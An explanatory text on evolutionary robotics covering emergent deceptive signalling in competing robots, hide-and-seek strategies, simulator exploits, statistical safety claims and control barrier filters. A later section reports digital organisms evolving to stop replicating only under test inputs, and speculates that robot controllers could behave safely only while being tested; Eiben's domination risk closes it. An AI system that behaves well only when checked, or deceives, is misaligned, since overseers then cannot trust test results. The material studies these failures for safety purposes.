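Competition can produce new behaviour without any reward for being different, because each side keeps changing what works for the other. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) evolved small wheeled robots that foraged in groups. The robots scored by finding food and avoiding poison, both of which were large red lights that a robot could tell apart only from close by. Each robot also had a blue light that the others could see. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* notes that the scenario did not especially encourage communication.

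Lehman and colleagues report that under conditions that favoured altruism, robots evolved to light up at the food, which helped others find it. In some of the groups where robots competed, some evolved to treat blue as a sign of food, and others then evolved to light up at the poison. The signal was deceptive in its effect because it drew competitors to the poison, but this does not require a robot to represent what another robot believes. *After 150 years of watching*, a paper on animal behaviour, cites the experiment as a sign that functionally deceptive behaviour can emerge at low levels of complexity.

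In a later experiment, robots again competed for food. Mitri and colleagues report that in the first generations, the robots learned to find it while flashing their lights at random. Robots gather at food, so even random flashing makes that part of the arena brighter and helps competitors. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) found in *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests* that selection quickly favoured robots that concealed this information, but that they never concealed it completely. According to Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, after about 500 generations some 60% of robots never lit up near food, and about 10% did so most of the time. A third were strongly attracted to blue light, and another third were repelled by it.

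Mitri and colleagues' explanation is relevant to novelty in general. As fewer robots lit up near food, blue light became a worse guide to it, so robots gained less by following the light. A robot that did light up near food therefore lost little. Selection against flashing there weakened, while mutation kept reintroducing the behaviour. The result was a stable mixture of behaviours, because selection barely favoured one over another.

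Lehman and colleagues add that some competing robots still lit up after finding food but hid the light by driving behind the food source. This detail comes from a personal communication, so it is weaker evidence than the published figures.

### Hide-and-seek, stage by stage

Baker and colleagues, at OpenAI, found a longer sequence of strategies with reinforcement learning. They used PPO to train teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Players could move, grab objects and lock them in place. The hiders earned +1 at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. The hiders had the first 40% of each episode to prepare. Six stages followed:

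1. The seekers chased and the hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders pushed boxes together into a shelter and locked them.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to climb over the walls of the shelter.
4. Ten million episodes later, the hiders had begun to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there.
5. By 380 million episodes in total, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto it, and riding it to the shelter. This worked because a player could push itself along while holding a box, even with no contact with the ground.
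6. The hiders locked every box before building the shelter.

The team reported that it had expected the fourth stage to be the last, so the final two were surprises. The reward had no term for boxes, ramps or exploration. PPO often includes a small entropy bonus, which could have helped by varying the actions, but it does not favour ramps over any other object.

The full sequence needed both a varied environment and a lot of data per update. Fewer stages appeared when the team made the arena less random. When it cut the data per update from the usual 64,000 chunks of experience to 16,000 or 8,000, training never reached the fourth stage.

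Competition could itself count as a mechanism for novelty, because once the hiders have shelters, chasing stops working and the seekers have to do something else. Unlike novelty search, which rewards any departure from past behaviour, competition rewards only departures that win. Researchers could test how much the changing opponent matters by training new seekers against a saved team of hiders that already builds shelters. If the seekers still learned to use ramps, a fixed but demanding opponent would be enough for that stage.

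Competition is also unreliable. Lehman and Stanley list three common ways it fails in evolutionary experiments: the two sides settle into a mediocre stalemate, they cycle through the same strategies, or one side gets so far ahead that the other has nothing to learn from.

### How much comes from the body and surroundings

Experiments on robot swarms provide the most direct counts of distinct behaviours, because simple robots moving together form patterns that people can name. Mattson and Brown (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, simulated 24 identical robots. Each robot had one sensor that detected whether another robot was straight ahead, and a controller of four numbers that set the speeds of its two wheels for each sensor reading. Earlier work had found six behaviours for this swarm, including circling in a ring, gathering in a cluster,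 following the walls and moving aimlessly.

| How the 12 controllers were chosen | Average number of distinct behaviours |
|---|---|
| At random | 3.2 |
| At random, after filtering out unpromising controllers | 4.9 |
| From novelty search with hand-chosen descriptors | 5.8 |
| From novelty search with learned descriptors | 6.0 |

The filter removed controllers that barely moved, stayed near their starting point or ignored other robots. This filtering alone accounted for more than half the difference between random controllers and novelty search, even though it did not measure the swarm's behaviour.

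The comparison also favoured novelty search. Each random batch contained only 12 controllers, whereas novelty search ran 100 generations of 100 controllers and then sorted the results into 12 groups. Gathering in a cluster, the rarest behaviour among the random controllers, appeared once in 120. At that rate, 10,000 random controllers would include about 83 examples. One sighting makes this estimate unreliable, but even a rate ten times lower would give about eight. A random search of the same size would probably have contained all six behaviours, though they would still have had to be picked out.

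When Mattson and Brown gave the robots a second sensor, they found two behaviours that nobody had reported for such simple robots. One was a ring of robots circling inside another ring, and the other was a dented loop. Both also turned up among 160 random controllers, the double ring twice and the dented loop once. Novelty search with learned descriptors did not find the dented loop.

In *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise*, Kaiser and Hamann (2024) rewarded predictability, which is nearly the opposite of novelty. Each of 100 simulated robots on a grid had one network to choose its moves and another to predict its next sensor readings. The score was the accuracy of the predictions, so evolution favoured swarms that made their own surroundings predictable. The robots did this by forming nine kinds of pattern, including lines, pairs, squares and clusters. On one medium-sized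 grid, 50 separate runs produced seven of the nine.

For each of 20 grid sizes, Kaiser and Hamann compared the evolved swarms with the best of 5,000 random ones, a search that used as many evaluations as one evolutionary run. The mix of patterns differed significantly on only two grids. With 50 runs per grid, the comparison could have missed moderate differences, but evolution clearly did not produce a largely new set of patterns. It did improve how well the robots formed them, as significantly more of the evolved robots were in their places on the 12 largest grids. Lines, pairs and squares, which need exact positions, were also more common after evolution.

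Kaiser and Hamann also tested novelty search on two of the grids. Across all 250,000 controllers it tried, novelty search produced more kinds of pattern than their own method, but most of the patterns were badly formed. When they counted only the 50 best-formed patterns, novelty search had fewer kinds than their method on the smaller grid and more on the larger one.

These swarms suit random controllers because four numbers are easy to guess and a pattern forms by itself as 24 robots repeat the same reaction. By contrast, riding a box to a shelter takes a long series of correct actions that random players would almost never complete. The share of novelty that comes from the body and surroundings alone therefore probably shrinks as behaviours become longer and more exact.

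### Selecting for novelty or searching harder

The argument for selecting for novelty is strongest when reaching a goal requires first moving away from it. Lehman and Stanley compare this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull, so you have to push your fingers further in to get free. A score for pulling the fingers apart would penalise the one movement that works. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* also argues that the more ambitious a goal is, the less its score reveals about the steps that lead to it.

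A stronger search that follows the same misleading score will only reach the dead end sooner. In many tasks, though, the score is not misleading. Hide-and-seek gave each side a useful signal at every stage, and PPO found the hexapod's upside-down gait by maximising distance. In those cases, a capable search and a rich setting were enough to produce behaviour that surprised people.

A team can test whether its score helps the search by comparing selection on that score with random selection, as Lehman and Stanley did. If the score does no better, as in the hard maze, the team should rewrite it or select for novelty. If the score does much better, novelty selection is mainly useful for building a collection of behaviours, such as spare gaits for a damaged robot. Lehman and Stanley also suggest combining the two, either by using novelty search to find a rough solution and an ordinary score to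 refine it, or by rewarding both at once.

Novelty in these algorithms also differs from surprise. Novelty search compares each behaviour with those the search has already tried, not with what people predicted. Its archive starts empty, so the first tripod walk counts as highly novel even though engineers expected it. An experiment on surprise would need a written forecast for all four sets of runs in the removal test, and would count only the gaits that the forecast left out. None of the experiments above did this, so the evidence that selecting for novelty produces more variety is much stronger than the evidence that it produces more surprises.

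## Checking the behaviour on the physical robot

Most of the gaits that novelty search and MAP-Elites collect have been run only in simulation. Running one on a physical robot tests whether it works under real physics, and the result helps identify which of the three causes produced the unexpected behaviour.

| Cause of the surprise | Likely result on the robot | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty simulator | The behaviour disappears | The Open Ant's jittering feet, which moved only the simulated robot |
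| Faulty score | The behaviour survives | Sims's tall creatures, since a real tower would also fall over |
| Valid surprise | The behaviour survives if the simulator got the relevant physics right | The arm that whipped its elbow to turn its base, which depends on friction in the dead joint |

Testing on the physical robot offers little protection against a faulty score. If a controller consistently makes the robot fall over both in simulation and in reality, a tester who checks only that the two behaviours match would approve it.

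Failure on the robot is harder to interpret. The behaviour might have exploited a simulator fault, or it might be a sound gait that fails if the motors are slightly weak. Comparing the behaviour with ordinary gaits from the same simulator can help. Suppose a tripod walk covers 4 m in simulation and 3.6 m on the robot, while the surprising gait covers 5 m in simulation and 0.5 m on the robot. The simulator is then probably wrong about something that strongly affects the surprising gait but barely affects the tripod walk.

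The tester also has to decide what counts as a successful transfer. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, counts a transfer as successful if the robot reliably performs the task, whether or not it moves as it did in simulation. That suits an engineer who wants a working robot, but someone tracing a surprising behaviour also needs to know whether that behaviour appears on the real robot. A hexapod that slid across the simulated floor might shuffle across the real one and still reach its goal, in which case the controller would have transferred without the sliding.

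The gap may also widen during a search, because evolution refines whatever scores well in simulation. In *The Influence of Robot Traits and Evolutionary Dynamics on the Reality Gap*, van Diggelen, Ferrante and colleagues studied when the gap appears and how it develops, using gaits evolved for six robot bodies over 100 generations. A team can check its own search by saving the best controller every ten generations and running each one on the robot. If the distance travelled keeps rising in simulation but stalls on the robot, the later generations have mostly been fitting the simulator's errors.

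### Adding noise to the simulator

Real sensors and motors never respond in exactly the same way twice, so an obvious remedy is to add noise to the simulated ones. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how much to add. They evolved neural networks that made a small wheeled Khepera robot avoid obstacles or drive towards a lamp. The simulator had no noise, the amount they had measured on the real robot, or twice that amount, and they ran each combination of task and noise level five times. They then loaded the controllers onto the robot and judged by eye how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. The table gives the average marks out of 10.

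| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles | Driving towards the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are subjective, but individual failures support the pattern. In one run without noise, the simulated robot circled the arena indefinitely by turning exactly 90° each time. The real robot's turns varied, so it could not settle into the circuit, and it hit objects because its network ignored one side.

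Another controller relied on the simulator's doubled noise. It used a light sensor on each side of the robot, and each sensor drove the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp, neither sensor received quite enough light to turn its wheel. In simulation, noise occasionally pushed both readings high enough at the same moment to move the robot forward, and the robot was nearly optimal at finding the lamp. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

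Realistic noise in simulation removes exploits that need perfect repetition, and it narrows the search by ruling out precise, brittle strategies. It adds little computation, but the team has to measure the robot's sensors and motors first. Jakobi and colleagues found that without noise, evolution tended to produce controllers that did extremely well from some starting positions and extremely badly from others.

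### Minimal simulations

Noise of this kind does not help with something that the simulator leaves out, or gets wrong in the same way every time. Jakobi's 1997 method makes such features useless to the controller:

1. The designer lists the few interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the task requires, and models them roughly.
2. Everything else in the simulator is filler. The program changes it at random from one trial to the next, so widely that a controller relying on it cannot score well consistently.
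3. The program also varies the modelled interactions a little between trials, so that the controller has to tolerate errors in the model.

The changes have to happen between trials because a controller can rely on noise that is present in every trial, as the lamp-seeking robot's did.

In Jakobi's first test, a Khepera robot drove down a corridor, passed a lamp on one side, and had to turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulator was about 300 lines of code and contained no junction. When the simulated robot reached the end of the first corridor, the program rotated it by 90° and moved it to the middle of a second corridor. A real robot there would have had the opening of the first corridor behind it, but the simulated one had a continuous wall. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest, and successful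 controllers came to work without relying on them.

One of the evolved networks made the correct turn on the real robot in all 60 trials, 20 in each of three corridors. The narrowest corridor was 11 cm wide, although the simulated ones were all at least 13 cm wide. In the second test, a robot with a camera successfully approached a white triangle and avoided a white square in 195 of 200 trials while lamps flashed overhead. These are strong results for two networks, but they do not measure the method's success rate across many evolved controllers.

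The method stops controllers from exploiting any filler that the designer has noticed and varied enough. Jakobi calls finding the filler the hardest part, because much of it is a subtle by-product of how the simulator was written. Controllers could still exploit a faulty score or a bug that behaves identically in every trial.

Evolution also becomes harder. For the triangle task, Jakobi first tried the type of network that colleagues had evolved on the real robot, but it failed in run after run. A different type succeeded after nearly 6,000 generations. That took about 12 hours on a workstation, and would have taken more than three years if the robot had performed every trial.

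Minimal simulations also deliberately narrow the range of behaviours that can evolve. Jakobi acknowledges that they take away evolution's ability to use whatever features of the world work, including ones nobody has thought of. For example, in a later experiment with an eight-legged robot, described in *Running Across the Reality Gap*, Jakobi built a simulator that matched the robot only when it was walking acceptably, with its belly off the ground and its supporting legs pushing in the right directions. The simulator reduced the robot's overall movement to two numbers, the speeds of its left and right sides. Jakobi reports perfect transfer to the real robot, but evolution could not have discovered an upside-down gait like the hexapod's, because this simulator could not represent a robot lying on its back.

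It is harder to tell how much the method narrowed the solutions to the triangle task. In *Robot Space Exploration by Trial and Error*, Jakobi, Husbands and Smith (1998) evolved controllers for this task using four kinds of neural network. More than 50 controllers were successful, meaning they reached the triangle in at least 30 consecutive trials on the real robot. All of these used one or both of two closely related strategies. In one strategy, the network compared two camera pixels, one above the other, as the robot turned. The triangle's sloping side lit the lower pixel well before the upper one, while the rectangle's vertical side did not.

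The simulator may have caused this uniformity by making the walls the only thing worth looking at, or the task may have few good solutions. The results cannot separate these explanations because every run used a minimal simulation. Evolving the same networks in a more complete simulator would help separate them.

### Predicting which behaviours will transfer

A minimal simulation depends on the designer knowing which parts of the simulator to distrust. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, use the robot to find out. Their transferability function takes a description of a solution and gives a score for how well the simulator matches reality for that solution. For the hexapod, the method would work roughly as follows:

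1. The team evolves gaits in simulation and runs a few very different ones on the robot.
2. For each gait, it measures how far the real movement departs from the simulated one.
3. It fits a statistical model that predicts this error from behaviour descriptors such as foot contact.
4. Evolution continues in simulation, now selecting for both a high score and a low predicted error. From time to time, the team tests another gait on the robot and updates the model.

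The algorithm can keep every gait that no other gait beats on both goals, instead of combining the goals into one number. Suppose gait A covers 5 m with a predicted error of 4 m, gait B covers 4 m with an error of 0.3 m, and gait C covers 3.5 m with an error of 1 m. The algorithm discards C because B goes farther with a smaller error, and it keeps A and B. An engineer who wanted a gait for the real robot would choose B.

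In a longer paper from the same year, *The Transferability Approach*, the three researchers applied the method to a small wheeled robot and to a four-legged robot with eight motors. For each, they needed only about ten experiments on the physical robot to find controllers that performed and transferred well.

This approach can remove a simulator exploit even if nobody knows what the simulator's fault is. However, the descriptors have to distinguish the exploit from behaviour that doesn't rely on the fault. If a jittering gait and a good walk had the same pattern of foot contact, the model would predict the same error for both. The approach also needs robot time and a reliable way to track how the robot moves.

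The method does not correct faulty scores and might make them worse. A robot that topples forward probably falls much the same way in simulation and reality, so it would score very high on transferability. A careful walk with many footfalls is harder to simulate and could score lower.

Selecting for agreement also keeps the search in regions where the simulator is accurate, so it loses any gait that would work on the robot but that the simulator models badly. Even a gait that goes further in reality than in simulation counts as a mismatch, although it would be useful.

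### Randomised simulation

Reinforcement learning for legged robots now commonly uses domain randomisation, which simulates many copies of the robot with different physical properties, such as weight, friction and motor strength. A single controller has to do well across all of them. This resembles Jakobi's variation between trials, but usually starts from a detailed simulator instead of a minimal one.

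In March 2025, the robotics company Figure described how it trained its Figure 02 humanoid to walk. It simulated thousands of robots at once, each with different physical properties, on varied ground and with trips, slips and shoves. Figure claims that this produced years of simulated experience in a few hours, and that ten physical robots then walked using the same network without further adjustment. A separate feedback loop on each robot corrected the motors' torque about a thousand times a second, so randomisation was not the only reason the network worked on the physical robots.

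The announcement omits the number of walks, the distance covered and the number of falls, so it is much weaker evidence than Jakobi's 60 trials. Even if the ten robots were a random sample and all worked perfectly, the failure rate among such robots could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) directly measured what randomisation adds. OpenAI trained controllers for a robot hand to turn a block to one target orientation after another. In ten trials on the physical hand, a controller trained with randomised simulation reached a median of 13 targets in a row, while one trained without randomisation reached a median of zero. The experiment compared one trained controller of each kind, but the difference is large.

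Randomisation removes exploits that work only at a particular value of a setting the team varies. A grip that works only when the block's friction is exactly 0.7, for example, will fail in most of the simulated copies. But an exploit can survive if it relies on a flaw in code that all the copies share. Sims's twitching swimmers could still have gained free energy even if their weight had been varied.

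The main difficulty is choosing the ranges. If they are too narrow, they may not include the real robot. If they are too wide, the controller may learn an overly cautious gait or fail to learn at all. Suppose friction varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.0. A bounding gait covers 12 m when friction is between 0.6 and 0.7 and falls over immediately otherwise. A shuffle covers 3 m on every floor. Bounding works in one-sixth of the simulated copies, so it averages 2 m, and training favours the shuffle. On a factory floor with a friction of 0.65, bounding would have gone four times as far.

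A controller that can infer the type of ground, like the network of Liu and colleagues, might avoid this trade-off by learning to bound on one floor and shuffle on another. Randomisation therefore restricts the behaviour of a controller without sensors, such as a set of fixed sine waves, more than it restricts that of one that can adapt as it moves.

### A circuit evolved on a physical chip

A team can avoid the reality gap by scoring every candidate on the hardware. The best-known example is an electronic circuit rather than a robot. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a field-programmable gate array, a chip of small logic cells whose functions and connections a user can set with a list of bits. Thompson used evolution to search for a setting of a 10 by 10 block of cells that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. For each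 candidate, the equipment configured the real chip, played it both tones and measured how clearly its output differed between them.

The task is difficult because each cell responds in billionths of a second, while the slower tone takes a thousandth of a second to repeat. An engineer would normally use a clock to measure the longer interval. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), the evolved circuit had no clock or external components. After about 5,000 generations, it could distinguish the tones.

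Thompson fixed cells at constant values and checked whether the circuit still worked. Fixing most of the 100 cells made no difference, but a few were essential even though no chain of connections linked them to the output. Thompson suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling, which digital designers normally try to keep out of their circuits. A simulator that modelled only the logic and the wiring would not have included such effects, so a circuit evolved in it could not have relied on them.

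The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked properly over a range of about 10 °C, roughly the range the chip had experienced during the experiment. When Thompson loaded the same design into a different part of the chip, it performed less well, presumably because no two areas of silicon are exactly alike.

This was a valid surprise by the definition used for robots, because the circuit distinguished the tones and broke no rule. The circuit was also fragile. It would probably have failed if the task had been to distinguish the tones on any chip of that model, at any ordinary room temperature.

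Evolving on hardware removes the difference between the simulator and the machine, but people still define the score and only partly understand the machine. Lehman and colleagues observe that evolution often exploits bugs in hardware as well as in simulations. The robots that spun towards a lamp had also evolved without a simulator. The conditions in later use can also differ from those during evolution.

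The triangle-finding robot had this problem before Jakobi used a simulator. His colleagues had evolved its earlier controllers on the real machine in about 36 hours, and these succeeded roughly 80% of the time in suitable lighting. They failed if someone opened the blinds during the day, and failed completely under the flashing lamps. The controllers Jakobi evolved in simulation did better under those lamps because they had evolved with brightness that changed from trial to trial, though they also used a different type of network.

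A team that evolves on hardware can also vary the conditions, by scoring each candidate on several chips at different temperatures, or on several robots with different battery levels and floor surfaces. This would select against solutions that suit only one machine, but it would take longer and might lose some of the efficiency that Thompson's circuit gained from its particular chip.

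## Making a safety claim about the controller

Once a controller works on the physical robot, someone has to decide how safe to call it, and the claim should go no further than the evidence. Here are three claims about the same hexapod, from weakest to strongest:

1. Nobody saw it cause harm in tests.
2. In a dry warehouse, it causes harm in fewer than one task in 1,000.
3. It cannot move within half a metre of a person, whatever the controller commands.

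The claim "Nobody saw harm" describes only the past, and it would be true even if a team had tested the robot once. A claim about a rate of harm is a prediction, so it needs a definition of harm, a number of trials and a description of the conditions. A claim that a limit always holds depends on a safety filter, a separate component that overrides any command that would break the limit. Such a claim can be true even if nobody understands the robot's gait, but it covers only that limit, so the hexapod could still knock a shelf onto someone from a metre away.

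### What 3,000 trials without a failure can support

Suppose the hexapod carries parts across a warehouse, and a failure means that it falls or hits someone. It completes 3,000 independent trials without failing. The upper limit on its failure rate, r, comes from the same calculation as for a gait that never appears in 20 runs:

(1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so r ≈ 0.1%

If the robot completes 3,000 trials without failing, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on its failure rate. The team can then say, with 95% confidence, that the robot fails in fewer than one task in 1,000 under the tested conditions. At 1,000 tasks a day, that still allows an average of up to one failure a day. The true rate may be much lower, but 3,000 trials are too few to show this.

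To lower the limit to one failure a year, the team would need about 1.1 million trials without a failure. At 20 seconds each, those trials would take more than eight months of continuous walking. A single failure in the original 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

The trials also have to be independent. If the team ran 100 trials on each of 30 floors, and each floor either always or never makes the robot fall, the team has tested only 30 independent cases. The limit is then about 10%.

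### Changed conditions and reused tests

The 0.1% limit applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials, even if the team calculated it correctly. Suppose the hexapod never falls on a dry floor but falls once in every 50 tasks on a wet one. If 1% of the test floors are wet, its failure rate in the tests is 0.02%, and it has a 55% chance of completing all 3,000 trials without a fall. In a building where half the floors are wet, it would fall in 1% of tasks, or ten times a day.

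Some harms cannot happen in the test. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) observes that simulated worlds in evolutionary robotics nearly always contain only what the task needs, such as walls and a target. If the simulation has no vases, the test cannot reveal that a robot would knock one over on its way to the target.

Choosing a controller by its test results also invalidates the upper limit on its failure rate. Say a search produces 100 controllers that each fail in 0.1% of tasks. Each has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure, so the chance that at least one will is more than 99%. If the team keeps that controller, its record reflects the number of candidates as much as its quality. To keep 95% confidence with 100 candidates, the team would have to raise the limit from 0.1% to about 0.25%. With a million candidates, the limit would be about 0.56%.

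It is simpler to choose the controller first and then run 3,000 new trials. If it fails and the team modifies it, the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different controller. Lehman notes that some evolutionary robotics experiments never test a controller outside the situations it evolved in. The scores from those experiments therefore give little idea of how badly the robot might behave in a new situation.

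### The organisms that stopped replicating during a test

When a test decides which candidates survive, the search can adapt to the test itself. A clear example comes from digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves inside a computer. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria on how these organisms evolve to cope with frequent mutations. Organisms that evolved to perform certain tasks had their code run faster and so replicated faster, an effect Ofria wanted to exclude.

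The system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first, as Ofria expected, but later began to rise.

The test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they appeared not to replicate and passed the test. In the normal environment, they replicated quickly. They didn't need to understand the test for this to evolve, because the system deleted fast mutants that behaved the same in both environments and spared those that happened to stop in response to the test inputs.

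Ofria first changed the test so that its inputs came from the same random distribution as in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms evolved that performed the speed-increasing tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing. Repeating the test would catch many of these organisms, but one that performed the task 10% of the time would still have a 59% chance of passing five tests in a row.

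Ofria's successful repair tracked replication rates along each line of descent instead of relying on the isolated test, and removed any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors.

Robot controllers could also come to behave safely only during tests. If a team always tests its hexapods on a safety rope, the rope's pull affects the tilt and joint readings. If the search discards every controller that falls during these tests, it could favour controllers that walk carefully only when the rope pulls. The team could vary or remove the rope, but it should also monitor the robot in service, as Ofria did with the organisms in his final fix. A learner could develop the same dependence if the test results affected its reward. A test that the team runs once, after the search has ended, cannot shape the controller in this way.

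### Searching for failures

Random trials are an inefficient way to find rare failures. If the hexapod falls once in 100,000 tasks, 3,000 trials have only a 3% chance of including a fall. A search can find failures more efficiently by using near misses to choose the next trial. If the robot almost falls on a slippery slope, the next trial can use a steeper or more slippery one.

Lehman suggests using quality-diversity algorithms to evolve test conditions for a fixed controller. With MAP-Elites, each cell could represent a combination of slope and friction, and the algorithm would keep the push that brings the robot's body closest to the ground in that cell. This produces a map of the conditions in which the robot falls. The team can exclude those conditions from its safety claim or try to fix the controller.

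Search algorithms have been used before to look for unexpected behaviour. Lehman cites a 2015 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which one run of a quality-diversity algorithm produced a varied set of images that reliably fooled an image-recognition network. In 2010, Goldsby and Cheng used novelty search to look for hidden behaviour in a robot's navigation system and a car's door-lock controller.

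Another approach is to train an opponent to make the robot fail. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested safety filters on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that had to jump a 25 cm gap. The opponent, a second learned policy, could push the robot anywhere on its torso, in any direction, with up to 30 newtons of force. Each filter faced this opponent for 1,000 episodes.

Results from adversarial tests need different wording from those of random trials, because the opponent picks the worst pushes it can find. A robot that fails in 10% of adversarial episodes might almost never fail in ordinary use. A single genuine failure still refutes a claim that the robot cannot fall. If the opponent finds no failures, the robot may be robust or the opponent may be weak, so the team should report how long the opponent searched and what it could change.

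A search for failures can also exploit simulator faults. It might find a push that topples the robot only because a foot has sunk into the simulated floor. Before changing the controller, the team should replay each failure with more accurate physics, and on the real robot if that is safe. If the team then retrains the controller on these failures, it needs new tests to support its final safety claim, because the failures are now training data.

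### How a safety filter works

Tests estimate how often a controller breaks a limit. A safety filter is meant to prevent it from doing so. Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which measures how far the robot is from breaking the limit. It is positive when the robot is within the limit and zero at the boundary. For an obstacle, h can be the gap between the robot and the obstacle. In a simple version, where the controller commands the robot's velocity directly, the filter allows a command only if

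∇h(q) · v ≥ −αh(q)

- q is the robot's position and v is the commanded velocity.
- ∇h(q) is the gradient of h, which points in the direction that increases the gap fastest. The left side is therefore the rate at which the gap would grow, and it is negative when the robot approaches the obstacle.
- α is a positive number that sets how quickly the robot may close the gap.

If α is 1 per second, a robot may approach an obstacle at up to 1 m/s from 1 m away and at up to 0.2 m/s from 20 cm away. At the boundary, it may not approach at all.

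If a command breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest command that does not:

v_safe = v + [(−αh − ∇h · v) / |∇h|²] ∇h

Suppose the robot is 20 cm from the obstacle, and the controller commands 0.5 m/s towards it and 0.3 m/s sideways. The filter reduces the approach speed to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways movement unchanged. The filter doesn't depend on how the controller produced the command, so it works for an evolved, learned or hand-written controller.

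The mathematical guarantee assumes that the robot executes the filter's commands exactly. With α at 5 per second, a robot 20 cm away may approach at 1 m/s. If its legs take 0.2 seconds to respond to a new command, it covers the remaining 20 cm before it begins to slow. A smaller α would leave more room for delay but make the robot start slowing farther from every obstacle.

### Training with a filter and then removing it

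Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained controllers with PPO while a filter corrected unsafe commands. An extra reward term penalised the controller for needing correction. They wanted the controller to learn to stay within the safety limit so that the filter could be removed after training.

They first tested this on a simulated robot, a disc that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table gives the share of 1,000 random layouts in which the robot succeeded.

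| Training | Filter on during the test | Filter off during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

The controller trained with only the filter had come to depend on it. Without the filter, it did worse than a controller trained without any protection. A team that trains with a filter therefore has to test the controller and filter as they will be used in service, because good results for the pair are weak evidence about the controller alone.

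The safety reward accounts for most of the success without a filter. The difference between 92.7% and 91.9% is small enough to be chance. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's movement, the rates were further apart, at 91.7% and 87.6%, which is better evidence that combining the reward and the filter helps. But removing the filter from the best controller raised its failure rate from 1% to about 7%. A filtered robot can also miss its goal by getting stuck, so the remaining 1% need not be collisions.

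Yang and colleagues then trained controllers for a Unitree G1 humanoid and ran them on the physical robot without a filter. When someone commanded the robot to walk into an obstacle, it changed speed and direction to avoid the obstacle. It also climbed steps 30 cm high. With a controller trained without the safety method, the robot caught its feet on the steps and stumbled. For the steps, the barrier function was the horizontal distance between the moving foot and the next riser.

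These demonstrations show that the controller can stay within the limits on a real humanoid, but nothing forces it to. The strongest suitable claim would be a failure rate, which would require counting failures over a set of trials. Yang and colleagues argue for removing the filter because noisy estimates of the robot's position make it hard to use on hardware, and because humanoids have little computing power to spare. But noisy position estimates can also cause the controller to make mistakes.

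Other teams do keep the filter on. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, a 2026 paper, describes one that runs 2,000 times a second on TOCABI, a humanoid with 33 joints. The filter is designed to tolerate differences between the robot and its mathematical model. In tests on the physical robot, it was used to keep the hands inside a set region during tai chi movements and to avoid obstacles while a person controlled the robot remotely.

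*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes ConstrainedMimic, a system that applies limits, both in simulation and on a physical G1, to already trained controllers. It assumes that the positions of surrounding objects are known. In practice, a camera might miss a person, and the system would then not stop the robot to avoid them.

### Limits that nobody stated

A filter enforces only the limits that someone has written down. *Winning a Won Game* shows how much the choice of requirement matters by comparing three filters for a robot jumping across a gap. With the first, which only had to avoid failure, the robot rarely completed the jump. The second also had to get the robot across, and often did, but the robot could still fall while landing because the requirement ended at the other side. The paper's own filter required the robot to cross, land and stay safe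 afterwards, and it succeeded significantly more often than the other two.

Unanticipated behaviour makes this harder, because people write limits for the movements they have in mind. The robot arm with the disabled gripper, for example, could not command its fingers, but it forced them open by hitting a box. A filter that blocked finger commands would not have prevented this. A limit on the force between the gripper and the box might have, but only if someone had thought to include it.

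Limiting outcomes is safer than limiting methods. A maximum contact force applies to any push, grasp or unforeseen movement, while a ban on closing the fingers applies to only one way of grasping. Limits on outcomes still leave gaps, so the team should also search for failures with the filter running and watch what the robot does.

### Does evolution make robots harder to control?

Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, argue that evolution severely weakens human control. Their main concern is physical robots that reproduce, with machines that print and assemble each new robot from a modified copy of its parents' design. They call this second-order engineering, because people build a system that builds the robots. They describe three risks:

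- Multiplication: robots reproduce so quickly that they use up space, energy or materials.
- Maladaptation: selection for a task favours harmful ways of doing it, such as taking houses apart for their stone.
- Domination: robots become more capable than people and start to arrange human life, which reduces human autonomy even if nobody is hurt.

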